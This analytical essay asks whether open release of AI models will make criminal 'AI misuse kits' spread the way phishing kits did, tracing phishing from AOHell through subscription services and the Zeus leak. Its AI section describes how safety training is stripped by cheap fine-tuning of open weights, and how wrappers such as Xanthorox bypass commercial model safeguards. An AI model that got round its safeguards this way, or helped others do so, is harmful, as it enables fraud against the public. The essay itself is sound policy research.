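# From phishing kits to AI misuse kits: does open release predict how criminal tools spread?

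## What is being compared, and what would count as a successful prediction?

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted organisation, usually in an email or text message, and leads the recipient to a fake website that collects passwords, card numbers or other sensitive information. In 2025 people reported it to the FBI more often than any other cybercrime, according to CyberScoop (2026). It can also lead to costlier frauds, such as business email compromise, in which a criminal uses or imitates a real business mailbox to redirect payments. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in reported losses from that fraud in 2025.

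Many phishers use a phishing kit, a package of ready-made fake pages and scripts that collects what victims type and sends it to the attacker. Kits started as hobbyists' scripts and grew into a subscription trade run by organised sellers. Some people expect artificial intelligence to follow the same path: a developer releases a model openly, somebody strips its safeguards or wraps it in a product, and criminals buy the result. In *IOCTA 2026* (2026), its assessment of organised crime on the internet, the European Union's police agency, Europol, warned more broadly that criminals can lower the barrier to entry and run larger operations as AI tools become more accessible. That may well be true, but the warning is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which tools, which criminals or how soon.

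### What a phishing kit leaves to the buyer

*Inside a Phisher's Mind* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2018) lists the few parts of a typical kit: a template that copies the look of a real site, code that captures what the victim enters and forwards it, and sometimes code that hides the page from security companies. The buyer still needs a server for the site, a list of people to write to and a way of sending the messages, each of which other criminals sell separately. Oest and colleagues concluded that, with so much on sale, people with very little technical skill or limited English can become successful phishers.

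In phishing-as-a-service, the seller runs the kit, hosting and support for a subscription, and the customer supplies the targets. Police disrupted LabHost, one of the largest such services, in April 2024 and arrested 37 people. Europol's *Organised crime online* describes a monthly subscription that covered kits and hosting, with a range of banks, postal services and telecoms companies to imitate that depended on the plan. Some sellers also offer session-stealing kits, which relay a real login between the victim and the genuine site and capture the logged-in session. This defeats many forms of multi-factor authentication (the extra code or prompt required after the password).

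Most kits are cruder than that. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. They found 284 with no means of hiding from security scanners, and 276 whose code had the same structure as another kit's. People copy kits far more readily than they improve them. The researchers could not say what the phishers then did with the stolen data.

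That last step, turning stolen access into money, is a separate trade. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network, and sorted 373,024 posts and comments into six stages that run from technical tools to laundering. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts at any other stage, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the work. Talk of AI was concentrated at the technical end. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned it, 682 came from the hacking community and eight from the two communities concerned with exploiting banks and laundering the proceeds. An account may not show everything its owner does, since somebody who discusses only card theft on Dread may launder money elsewhere. But if most fraudsters do one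 job and rely on others for the rest, a better tool for one job removes only one of several obstacles. An AI product that writes the message or builds the page, for example, still leaves the fraudster needing a way to get the money out of the bank and launder it.

### Open-weight models, hosted models and AI misuse kits

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model without paying for that training. Users reach a hosted model through a company's servers, so the company can monitor their activity and cut off their access.

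*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

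The two categories overlap, because companies also host open-weight models. Running one at home can take substantial computing power and expertise, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out, but various companies let people use the same models cheaply on their servers. A criminal who relies on an open-weight model may therefore be a customer of one of these companies. The company can close the account but can't withdraw the weights, so the criminal can move to another host or buy the hardware.

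Developers safeguard most models with training and filters meant to make them refuse harmful requests. A filter is usually a separate program, so anyone who runs a private copy of the model can leave it out. Removing the safeguards added by training takes fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples and can also add skills. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, for under $200 of computing. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Safeguards can therefore be removed without open weights, although open weights make removal cheaper and permanent.

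An AI misuse kit is a packaged product that gives its user a model, or a workflow run by models, set up for crime. A seller can make one by fine-tuning an open-weight model or by building a wrapper, which puts the seller's own interface and instructions around somebody else's model. Xanthorox is a wrapper that its sellers advertised as an independent model. Google reported in 2026 that it ran on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. According to the security company Rapid7, most products in the wider market depend on wrappers, repackaged interfaces, fine-tuned open-weight models or some mixture of these, and few if any use a model that criminals trained from scratch.

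For the comparison with phishing, it matters a great deal whether a product is a fine-tuned open-weight model or a wrapper around a closed hosted model. The fine-tuned model exists because of an open release. The wrapper would exist even if nobody had ever published any weights, and the company behind the hosted model can switch it off. The two may look the same to the buyer, and news reports call both "criminal AI".

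### Four claims and their tests

The prediction contains four claims, which can be right or wrong independently of one another.

The speed claim is that open release comes before misuse and hastens it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a strong version of this claim, that misuse can spread "almost immediately" after a release. Testing it takes a comparison as well as dates, because developers publish open-weight models so often that any new crime will follow one of them. The claim gains support if a given kind of misuse appears sooner, or grows faster, where criminals have open weights than where they have only hosted models, and loses support if they were already doing the same thing by another route. A substitute is any such route to a withheld capability, and a release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it.

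Timing is one way to check the claim. The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year. Until the open-weight models catch up, only the hosted model has the newest abilities, so a crime that needs those abilities and appears during the lag counts against the claim. It is also easy to credit the wrong release, as the Dread data show. Mentions of AI there rose from 1.4 a month to 29.1 after November 2022, a break that Sundriyal and colleagues mark by the launch of ChatGPT, a hosted model. Mentions are not crimes, but these give no reason to think that criminals waited for open weights before taking an interest.

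The claim about order is that amateurs adopt first and professionals later, as hobbyists came before organised sellers in phishing. Supporting it would require a dated record of beginners using a tool successfully before established groups took it up. Evidence that skilled groups adopted the tool first would count against the claim. So would evidence that beginners tried it and gave up, since trying a tool is not the same as adopting it. People who worry about open release do not all expect the same sequence. Europol writes of a lower barrier to entry, whereas Özcan and colleagues say that open weights can lower the barrier for "well-resourced actors", who can presumably afford the hardware and the staff. Beginners also ask questions on public forums while professionals have good reason to keep quiet, so amateurs would seem to come first even if both groups had started on the same day.

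Packaging means that sellers turn free material into paid services. The phishing precedent sets a demanding standard, since LabHost had paying subscribers and working infrastructure. An advertisement for a criminal chatbot is weak evidence by comparison. A product with repeat customers, built on an identified open-weight model, would be stronger evidence. The claim fails if buyers mostly use ordinary commercial chatbots or download free models themselves. A flourishing trade in wrappers around closed hosted models would partly support it, by showing that criminals pay for convenience as they did with phishing, but the sellers would not be packaging free material. Rapid7 reports subscriptions, private support channels and delivery over the messaging service Telegram, in a market "far less mature or stable" than its legitimate counterpart. This is some evidence of packaging, but it does not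 show whether the products depend on openly released models.

Persistence is the claim that closing a service leaves the free material in circulation. Taken literally, this is almost certain. Download sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people already have. Phishing kits persist similarly. Oest and colleagues examined the configuration files that kits use to block unwanted visitors and found that most had not changed for over a year before deployment, and a few dated from 2009.

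Files can easily survive a shutdown, so a better test is whether the crime continues with them. If a service closes and successors soon appear on the same weights and win back its customers, the claim holds in the sense that matters to victims. If the customers leave, or the successors run on a company's hosted model, the leftover weights made little difference. Surviving files can also become outdated. The older kits in Oest and colleagues' sample were still trying to block security companies that no longer existed.

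### Evidence from companies with something to sell

Much of what is known about criminal AI comes from security vendors. They see attacks that nobody else sees, but only those that reach their own customers or researchers, and they sell protection against the threats they measure. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) says that vendors and the cybersecurity press have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. It adds that vendors and AI companies generally don't share the underlying data, so outsiders cannot redo the count.

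In June 2026, Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* reported that the security company Huntress had seen a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Huntress linked much of the increase to phishing-as-a-service platforms that include AI-powered workflows. The increase may be real, but the percentage doesn't show how common the technique was, since a rise from 10 cases to 148 would produce the same figure. It also doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI rather than from the kits and the hosting.

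Such reports are still useful. When a vendor has taken a product apart, its account is good evidence that the product exists and of what it runs on, and Google's account of Xanthorox should be used for that purpose. It is much poorer evidence of how many criminals use the product, how much they earn, or whether they would have managed without it, and the claims about speed and order depend on those questions. Laboratory demonstrations have a different weakness. Hughes and colleagues argue that what well-resourced researchers can make a model do is a poor guide to what criminals find worth doing.

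Academic work isn't fully independent of the industry either. Ousat and colleagues drew 732 of their kits from a security company's feed, and Oest and colleagues got theirs from Cofense, which sells anti-phishing products. But both teams published how they gathered and counted their samples, and Ousat and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound on what exists.

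## How did phishing kits turn from hobbyists' scripts into subscription services?

The first automated tool for tricking people out of their passwords that anyone could obtain appeared in January 1995. It was a feature of AOHell, a program for users of the dial-up internet service America Online (AOL). Rekouche, who wrote AOHell, tells its history in *Early Phishing* (2011). Much of the account rests on one person's memory, but it is unusually frank about who used the program and why.

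### Teenagers on AOL

In 1994 Rekouche was 16 and belonged to a small circle of AOL hackers. AOL charged $3.50 an hour, and the hackers wanted free, anonymous access. They could open an account with invented card details, but AOL closed it after trying to verify the billing information. A paying subscriber's account lasted longer, so one of the hackers had started posing as an AOL employee and asking new members for their passwords. That summer he taught the trick to Rekouche. Only the two of them and perhaps a few others used it that year. AOL usually closed the account they were working from within five minutes, which left little time to send messages by hand.

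AOHell sent phishing messages automatically and could reach 200 to 300 people before AOL disconnected it. Rekouche, its author, wanted people who knew very little about computers to be able to use it, so it came with ready-written messages and a help file that explained what phishing was and how to get the best results. *Exploring Historical and Emerging Phishing Techniques and Mitigating the Associated Security Risks*, a 2015 paper, calls it a free tool available to everyone. Rekouche sent unsolicited copies to everyone in AOL's chat rooms for teenagers, most of whom wanted it for features other than phishing, such as one that knocked friends offline. By September 1995, when he stopped work on it, dozens of similar programs already existed, and hundreds followed over the next several years. Most people who phished on AOL were teenagers doing it for fun and the approval of their peers.

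Early phishing was easy partly because it all happened inside AOL. A phisher needed no website, server or mailing list, because the victims were in AOL's chat rooms and replied there. Most phishers also had no need to turn what they stole into money, because they wanted the account itself. Those who went after bank logins a few years later had none of these advantages.

### Free kits and organised gangs

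Rekouche says organised criminals moved into phishing in the early 2000s. Moore, Clayton and Anderson (2009) say in *The Economics of Online Crime* that online crime became a serious industry in about 2004. Until then, a typical card fraudster did every job alone. He might buy a machine for encoding cards, take a job in a shop to copy customers' cards, and go out at night to steal from cash machines.

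Online black markets let criminals divide this work. A phisher could hire a spammer to send the emails, then sell the stolen logins to a broker without knowing how to empty the accounts. The broker sold the logins to a "cashier", who emptied the accounts and moved the money through "mules", people who had answered a job advertisement and often didn't know they were forwarding stolen funds. Moore and colleagues give advertised prices from 2008 of $10 to $100 for a bank login and 40 cents to $20 for a card.

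Free phishing kits were available online by August 2004, when Virus Bulletin's *Phish it yourself* (2004) reported that researchers at the security company Sophos had found them. The kits contained the graphics, code and text for a fake banking site, along with software for sending the emails. Users still had to find hosting for the site and a buyer for the stolen logins. Kits were also on sale by January 2007, when Schneier on Security's *Do-it-Yourself Phishing Kit* (2007) cited a report from the magazine PC World that did not give the price.

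Sophos's account of who was phishing in 2004 does not fit the usual story of hobbyists followed by professionals. In Help Net Security's *Do-It-Yourself Phishing Kits Found On The Internet*, Sophos consultant Graham Cluley said that phishing had until then been "largely the work of organised criminal gangs", and that free kits would bring in amateurs. Sophos sold anti-spam software, so it had an interest in predicting a flood of new attackers, but it had much less reason to invent existing gangs. If Cluley was right, amateurs came first on AOL, where phishers wanted free internet access, but professionals were the first to phish for money in bank accounts. The usual story would then describe the first few years of phishing better than the trade that developed afterwards.

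The best-documented of the early gangs is Rock Phish, named after a folder in its early web addresses. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) monitored several thousand phishing sites in the spring of 2007 and attributed about half of all reported addresses to this group. An ordinary phisher put a fake page on a hijacked computer, where it stayed until the computer's owner or internet provider removed it. Rock Phish used hijacked computers only as relays to a server elsewhere that held as many as 20 fake bank sites. If a defender shut down one relay, visitors reached the same sites through another.

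The design kept Rock Phish sites online longer. They lasted 95 hours on average, with a median of 55, while ordinary phishing sites lasted 62 hours, with a median of 20. Moore and Clayton estimated that a typical site caught 18 people if it stayed up for a day and eight more on each further day. At that rate, a site would catch about 31 victims in 62 hours and about 42 in 95 hours. They also estimated that banks lost about $160 million a year to ordinary phishing sites and a similar amount to Rock Phish, though they called this a ballpark figure.

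Running such an operation took skill and constant attention. The Rock Phish gang registered hundreds of web addresses at a time under false names, paid for them with stolen cards, and moved on when a registrar noticed. According to Moore and colleagues, it turned to Hong Kong addresses in March 2007 and to Chinese ones in May, after the authorities in Hong Kong had begun to react. Rock Phish kept this machinery for its own frauds, while later services rented out the same kind of expertise.

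### From licensed kits to full services

16Shop, a kit first aimed at Apple customers, was partway between a file and a service. The security company Group-IB traced sales to at least November 2017 and found prices from $60 for pages imitating Amazon to $150 for American Express. According to *16Shop*, an analysis by the internet infrastructure company Akamai, the alleged developer was an Indonesian who used the name "devilscream" and had the skills for a legitimate career in software. The kit contained hundreds of files, supported ten languages and changed its layout for mobile phones.

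Buyers got a licence, as with ordinary commercial software. Each time somebody opened the main page, the kit contacted the developer's system to check that the user was authorised, and it stopped working if the check failed. But pirated copies were circulating by late 2018, and at least one had a hidden backdoor that also sent the stolen data to a third party.

Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the developer told an Indonesian security blog he had handed the project to others by early 2020. Indonesian police arrested an administrator in 2021 or 2022 (accounts differ), and the security company Trend Micro thinks later versions were probably cracked copies. In August 2023, INTERPOL announced that the platform had been shut down and that its tools had compromised more than 70,000 people in 43 countries (*Notorious phishing platform shut down, arrests in international police operation*,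 2023).

INTERPOL called 16Shop phishing-as-a-service, but its customers did more themselves than that term suggests. According to Trend Micro, a subscriber installed a control panel and edited a configuration file. This took no programming, but the subscriber needed a server for the panel and had to bring victims to the phishing page.

BulletProofLink, which Microsoft exposed in September 2021, took over most of those jobs. Computing's *Microsoft warns of a large-scale phishing-as-a-service operation* reports that once a customer had paid, the operators hosted the site, installed the template, and collected the victims' passwords for the customer. They could also send the fraudulent emails. The service had more than 100 templates imitating well-known brands. Customers could also buy just a template and run the rest themselves, according to ITPro's *Microsoft exposes BulletProofLink 'phishing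 as a service' criminal enterprise*.

The prices give some idea of what customers valued. New templates cost $80 to $100 each in a separate store, according to Computing, close to what 16Shop charged. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft Security details extensive phishing service operation* (2021) reported that a one-time hosting link cost as little as $50 and the full service cost $800 a month. These are list prices, and nobody knows how many people paid the top rate, but the operators thought they could charge eight to ten times as much for a month of service as for the files. LabHost later sold kits and hosting together in much the same way.

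By the 2020s, phishing services had made a much harder crime nearly as simple to start as phishing on AOL had been. A customer needed money, a list of targets and some plan for the stolen logins. A teenager with AOHell had needed even less, but only because AOL was so easy to steal from.

### What researchers found in collected kits

Many phishers never bought anything so elaborate. Researchers can see this because phishers often leave their kits on the servers they use, where security companies collect them. Oest and colleagues studied 1,794 live kits from 933 web domains, retrieved in the first half of 2016. The kits contained 2,313 files for turning away unwanted visitors, but only 153 were distinct after the researchers removed comments and blank lines.

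Some of that repetition came from a handful of kits that contained the same file in many folders. But copies of a file turned up an average of 87 days apart, and almost every kit came from a different domain, so Oest and colleagues concluded that phishers regularly reuse kits. Often it may have been the same phisher moving a kit to a new domain. They also found that 53.3% of the 172,620 phishing web addresses they examined from the first half of 2017 were on domains more than a year old. Phishers seldom have reason to register a domain and leave it idle for a year, so many of these were probably hijacked legitimate sites, which is how kit users without a hosting service typically got a server.

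Ousat and colleagues found similar copying in kits from several years later. They sorted kits with similar code into 171 groups. The largest group held 17 kits, all aimed at banks, that appeared between November 2022 and February 2023. These kits differed mainly in a few messages to the victim, some intermediate pages, and the address that received the stolen data. Elsewhere in the sample, 126 kits contained an identical set of files for keeping out security scanners. Evasion methods hardly changed between 2020 and 2023.

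Identical code could come from a popular seller with many customers or from a free kit that many people had copied. Both would leave the same traces, so the code alone is not enough to tell which of them produced a given group.

The kits' takings may have been uneven, even though their code was uniform. Ousat and colleagues found that many kits contained automated Telegram accounts, which phishers used to receive stolen data. They monitored these accounts for 101 days and recovered 370 payment cards, which came from only 33 kits. Other kits may have sent their data by email, or collected it when the researchers were not monitoring them, so these figures don't cover all earnings. Still, they fit a trade in which many people can deploy a kit but far fewer steal much with it.

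What researchers find also depends on where they collect kits. Of the kits from the security company's live feed, 42.9% used Telegram, compared with about 10% of those from a public repository. Earlier studies, which Ousat and colleagues summarise, ranged from 70 Dutch kits to 2,064 kits. All of these studies depend on obtaining the code. Researchers can collect much less from a service that keeps its software on its own servers, so these samples probably overstate the share of phishing that runs on old, copied files. They still show that such files remained in use well after subscription services had appeared.

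### RaccoonO365 as a business

Microsoft has published a detailed account of one such service, RaccoonO365, which sold subscriptions for stealing logins to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. In September 2025, Microsoft used a court order from New York to seize 338 websites associated with the service. Microsoft was acting for its own customers and had reason to stress the danger, but its investigation produced figures that outsiders rarely see.

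The operators advertised on Telegram, where they had more than 850 members. Microsoft identified the leader as a man in Nigeria with a background in programming and believes he wrote most of the code. He and his associates divided the work of developing the service, selling it, registering web domains under fictitious names and giving customers technical support. Subscribers could enter up to 9,000 email addresses a day and got techniques for circumventing multi-factor authentication. Shortly before the seizure, the group started advertising an AI add-on.

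Microsoft traced at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency payments and estimated that this represented 100 to 200 subscriptions, or $500 to $1,000 each, though the true number of subscriptions was probably higher. The kits had been in use since July 2024, so the known revenue comes to about $7,000 a month, which had to pay several people and cover domains and servers. Even if the real figure was several times higher, this was a small business. Its Telegram channel had 850 members, several times the estimated number of subscriptions, so a channel's membership can't be taken as a count of its customers.

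The customers' known results were also modest. Microsoft attributes at least 5,000 stolen logins in 94 countries to the kits, or 25 to 50 for each estimated subscription. On the known figures, subscribers paid around $20 per login. Whether that was a good price depended on how they used the logins. Microsoft says that other security measures kept some of them from leading to fraud or a compromised network, but a single working login at the right company could lead to ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays.

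The capacity of a criminal service is a poor measure of the harm it does. If 100 to 200 subscribers used their full allowance every day, they would send at most roughly 330 million to 660 million emails a year, and Microsoft does refer to "potentially hundreds of millions". A single subscriber using the full allowance could write to 270,000 addresses in one month, yet the whole service is known to have stolen only about 5,000 logins in over a year. Perhaps customers used only a fraction of what they had paid for, very few recipients fell for the emails, or Microsoft saw only a small part of the theft.

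### Why selling a service beat selling a file

Subscription services appealed to sellers partly because they could serve customers who couldn't use the tools on their own. Hughes and colleagues describe an early market in cybercrime tools that were hard to use, and a second market that grew up around it to help buyers configure and operate them. As the tools improved and became more standardised, producers could make more money by selling access and support together. Customers then paid for a working result, including help that didn't come with a file alone.

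Hughes and colleagues' account describes cybercrime in general and was not derived from phishing sellers' financial records, but it fits what those sellers offered. BulletProofLink and RaccoonO365 both provided customer support, and much of what BulletProofLink sold was routine work. *Crime is boring* argues that all of cybercrime has become industrialised in this way, with tedious maintenance jobs outsourced to poorly paid contractors. Somebody has to replace blocked domains and explain the control panel to confused subscribers, and many would-be fraudsters would presumably rather pay for this work than do it themselves.

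Piracy gave sellers another reason to host the phishing pages themselves. Anyone who buys a file can copy it and give it away or resell it, and the original seller gets nothing. 16Shop tried to prevent this with a licence check, but the check was in code that the buyer held, so somebody could remove it. A seller who hosts the pages can keep the important code from customers and stop serving those who don't pay.

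Phishing pages also need regular upkeep. Companies redesign their login pages, so a convincing fake may look wrong within months, and defenders block the domains it uses. A person with a downloaded kit has to find and fix these problems alone, whereas a service can make one repair for all its subscribers. CyberScoop reported that one Akamai researcher saw a "factory-like production cycle" among kit sellers, who turned out pages for dozens of brands. A service can spread the cost of upkeep over many customers, which a lone phisher can't do.

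Monthly fees matter more to a criminal business than to a legal one because a gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares. It must pay for new products out of its profits, which is easier with regular subscriptions than with occasional sales. Researchers writing on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compared cybercrime to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Hosting the phishing pages also let BulletProofLink's operators keep a copy of every stolen password and sell it, in competition with their own paying customers. Microsoft calls this practice "double theft".

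Selling a service was more profitable than selling a file, but it also left sellers more exposed to investigators. Somebody who posts a free kit and disappears has no servers to seize and no payments to trace. RaccoonO365's operators accidentally revealed a secret cryptocurrency wallet, which helped Microsoft identify them, and INTERPOL got important information about 16Shop through the American company that hosted its servers.

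### Six stages of a criminal innovation

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and examines what lets a new crime start, grow and eventually stop growing. Its account has six parts: preconditions, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, weak defence, and saturation. Applying this account to phishing helps distinguish what kits changed from what stayed the same.

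The preconditions are whatever has to exist before anyone can commit the crime. On AOL, they were many inexperienced newcomers and a sign-up system that accepted invented billing details. Bank phishing needed customers who used passwords to access their money, and it became much more profitable once there were people willing to buy stolen logins. Kit authors created none of these conditions, and even a perfect copy of a bank's login page would have been worthless where nobody banked online.

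Kits did the most to make phishing easier to take up. AOHell's help file explained to beginners how phishing worked, the free kits of 2004 gave them ready-made websites, and BulletProofLink hosted the sites for them.

Phishing first grew through automation, which let one AOL user write to hundreds of people in five minutes. Email then removed the limits of the chat room, especially once criminals could rent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to send it. Moore and colleagues say that botnets sent nearly all spam by 2009. Subscription sellers could grow by adding paying customers, without finding victims themselves.

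A bottleneck is something that stops a crime from growing even when plenty of people can commit it. AOL's five-minute disconnections were one, and the removal of fake websites was another until Rock Phish found a way to outlast it. Getting the money out has been a harder problem to solve. Criminals must keep recruiting new mules, because a mule becomes liable for the missing money once the bank discovers the fraud. Hughes and colleagues name cashing out, administration and customer management among the "boring" jobs that criminals must automate before many of their businesses can grow. More stolen logins may only leave more criminals competing for the same people who can cash out.

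Phishing survived its early years because defences were weak. AOL knew that its sign-up system encouraged throwaway accounts but kept it because easy registration brought in members. According to Rekouche, it was also slow to warn its customers. Banks later removed fake sites within days, but Moore and colleagues found that banks slowed removal significantly by refusing to share information about those sites. Sites that recruited money mules stayed up far longer because the harm was spread across the industry and no single bank felt responsible for pursuing them. Police forces were set up to cooperate across borders on rare, serious crimes, but phishing consists of a vast number of small ones.

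Saturation is the hardest part to find in the evidence. It should appear when phishers compete for the same victims and each attack earns less. Figures from Britain's banking trade association seem to show this, with phishing attacks up 726% between 2005 and 2006 and losses up only 44%, but Moore and colleagues cite them as an example of unreliable statistics from an interested party. Rock Phish also gave each email its own web address, which made some counts of attacks far too high. More recent evidence from the kits' code hints at crowding, since Ousat and colleagues found 22 kits that all imitated Bank of America. Yet phishing still topped the FBI's complaint figures in 2025, so any saturation has come at a very high level of activity.

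## Did free and leaked attack tools cause the spread that followed?

Free phishing kits were online by August 2004, and phishing kept growing for years afterwards. That fits the claim that free release makes criminal tools spread faster, but the kits may have had little to do with the growth. In the same years, more people began to bank online and phishers gained a market where they could sell stolen logins to specialists, so phishing might have grown almost as fast if every kit had cost $50.

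The evidence is indirect because no one can observe how the 2000s would have gone without free kits. It includes who gave tools away and why, whether attacks increased once a tool became public, and which free tools criminals ignored. On balance, this evidence supports a weaker claim than the one under test. Free tools saved criminals work, and infections multiplied within weeks of the release of the Mirai botnet's code. But the equally famous leak of the banking malware Zeus led to new variants without any visible rise in the number of targets.

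### Free kits that stole from their users

Many free phishing kits secretly sent the stolen details to someone other than the person using the kit. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, in *There is No Free Phish*, studied kits collected over two months in 2008 from 21 websites that gave kits away and from live phishing sites whose operators had forgotten to delete the original package. Without duplicates and broken kits, the sample had 353 kits from the giveaway sites and 150 from the live sites. The researchers ran each kit on an isolated machine, entered invented details and recorded where the kit sent them. They counted a kit as backdoored if it also sent the details to an address that was disguised in its code.

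By this test, 129 of the giveaway kits (37%) and 61 of the live ones (41%) had a backdoor. Twenty of the live kits sent their data to addresses that also appeared in kits from the giveaway sites. Phishers had apparently used these kits without noticing that somebody else was collecting the data.

A free kit of this sort gave its author unpaid labour. The person who deployed it did the remaining work and risked arrest, while the author received the stolen logins. Cova and colleagues concluded that the kits had two sets of victims, the public and inexperienced phishers. BulletProofLink's operators later exploited paying customers in the same way.

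Phishing kits continued to include hidden recipients for the stolen data. The security company Imperva examined 1,019 kits, some from a list compiled in 2016 and the rest from a feed of live phishing sites, and found hidden recipients in about 25% of them. The share was more than a third among kits in the large families that shared code or other features. Imperva attributed about half of all the kits to a small group of experienced phishers. One common signature in the code led to somebody who gave away some tools and phishing pages and sold others, along with hosting. For such a seller, a free kit could also serve as an advertisement.

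Some backdoors gave whoever planted them control of the server running the kit, not just a copy of the stolen data. Wright (2017) collected more than 3,200 unique kits in a month for *Phish in a Barrel*, a Duo Security study, and found one such backdoor over 200 times. It was in a file meant to block security scanners. Phishers often copy such files from kit to kit, so whoever planted the backdoor may not have written any of the kits that contained it.

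All three studies relied on kits that careless phishers had left on the server or that anyone could download. Cova and colleagues found no live kits at web addresses that phishers had probably registered specially for an attack, although these made up 34% of the addresses they checked. They suspected that more experienced phishers used such addresses and covered their tracks. The proportion of backdoored kits therefore applies mostly to beginners, but they are the people whom free kits supposedly brought into phishing.

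The backdoors in free kits are some evidence that the kits caused phishing. An author who planted one must have expected newcomers to use the kit and catch victims, or there would have been no stolen logins to collect. But many of those newcomers might have used another kit if this one hadn't been available, in which case the backdoor diverted stolen logins without increasing the number stolen. Kit authors also had a reason to give kits away only because stolen logins were already worth money, so free release was part of an existing trade rather than an outside event that started it.

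### Session-stealing tools from security researchers

Evilginx and Modlishka are the best-known free tools for stealing logged-in sessions. Security researchers wrote and published them for penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weak points by attacking their systems, but anyone can download the code, including criminals.

It is hard to tell from the dates whether criminals got the idea from these tools. Malwarebytes' *Intercepting 2FA* says that criminals were building ways around two-factor authentication into their kits as early as 2017. Kondracki, Amin Azad and colleagues collected 13 versions of Evilginx, Modlishka and a similar tool called Muraena for *Catching Transparent Phish*, and the oldest dated from about two years before their study, which appeared in 2021. However, the oldest Evilginx release in the set was numbered 2.0, so an earlier version had presumably come out.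 Criminals could also manage without special software by entering each victim's password and code on the real site by hand, though this was slow.

Commercial versions did follow the free tools. The Record's *More than 1200 phishing toolkits capable of intercepting 2FA detected* (2021) included adverts from a criminal forum, and RaccoonO365, which sold ways around multi-factor authentication by subscription, was in use by July 2024. The free tools were available years before RaccoonO365, but this doesn't show that its developers needed them.

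Kondracki and colleagues measured how widely attackers used session theft between March 2020 and March 2021. A site that relays a login takes longer to answer certain requests, because it has to pass them on to the real site. The researchers trained a program to recognise these delays and some traits of the software that encrypts the connection. They ran it on 841,711 web pages, which they found mainly by watching for new security certificates issued to addresses that resembled those of well-known brands. The program flagged 7,081 sites, and the researchers confirmed 1,220 of them by hand, or about 100 a month.

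The researchers found more sites as the year went on and took this as a sign of growing adoption. Some of the rise may have come from changes in how they searched. Partway through, they stopped using two lists of reported phishing sites and added a new source of addresses, which eventually supplied most of the sites that the program flagged. The count also fell in December 2020, when their sources supplied fewer addresses.

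The total also does not measure how much session theft was due to the published tools. The program detects relaying in general, and in a test it recognised each of the three tools with at least 96% accuracy after training only on the other two. Some of the 1,220 sites may therefore have run on private software. There were probably many more sites than the researchers found, because they watched for imitations of only 22 brands.

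Session theft seems to have become far more common since then. SiliconANGLE's *Barracuda report finds phishing kits doubled* (2026) reports close to 10 million attacks in late 2025 from a single kit, Mamba 2FA. The figure comes from Barracuda, which sells protection against phishing. It counts attacks, whereas Kondracki and colleagues counted websites, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Still, if a lack of free code had been the main obstacle for criminals, most of the growth would probably have come soon after the first releases.

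The growing use of two-factor authentication better explains the timing. When a password was enough to get into most accounts, few phishers had reason to steal sessions. The Record expected most phishing operations to adopt the method as two-factor authentication spread, and Malwarebytes also linked the kits' popularity to this trend. Criminals would have wanted such tools even if researchers had published none. Publication probably saved them development work and may have brought the attacks forward, but no one has shown by how much.

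### Two leaks with different results

Leaks offer a cleaner test because the code becomes public on a known date. Zeus is a kit for building and controlling a botnet, mostly to steal from bank accounts. It came to light in 2007, and its source code stayed private until someone leaked it in May 2011. Most people would have expected the leak to lead to more banking malware, as Rashid (2011) did in *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware*.

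*Why Them?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, 2014) tested that prediction. Computers infected with Zeus regularly download a file of instructions that lists the websites to attack. The researchers obtained about 11,000 of these files from the Dutch security company Fox-IT. The files came from 2,131 botnets and dated from January 2009 to March 2013, which covers more than two years before the leak and nearly two years after it.

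Attackers used Zeus against an average of 601 web domains a month, of which 112 were new targets. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found a fairly stable ceiling on both numbers, which held after the leak. In 2012 attackers targeted 17 countries they had not targeted before but dropped 18 others. The number of active botnets didn't increase either. The researchers concluded that the market for Zeus attacks "did not expand as theory and experts predicted".

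Zeus had targeted only 175 of the roughly 6,500 American financial institutions with a website, so a shortage of targets did not limit the attacks. Nor did a shortage of software, since over 90% of the code for altering a bank's web pages stayed the same from one attack to the next, which suggests that criminals were sharing, selling or stealing it. Something else must have limited the attacks, and Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suggest it was the recruitment of money mules, which free software did not make easier.

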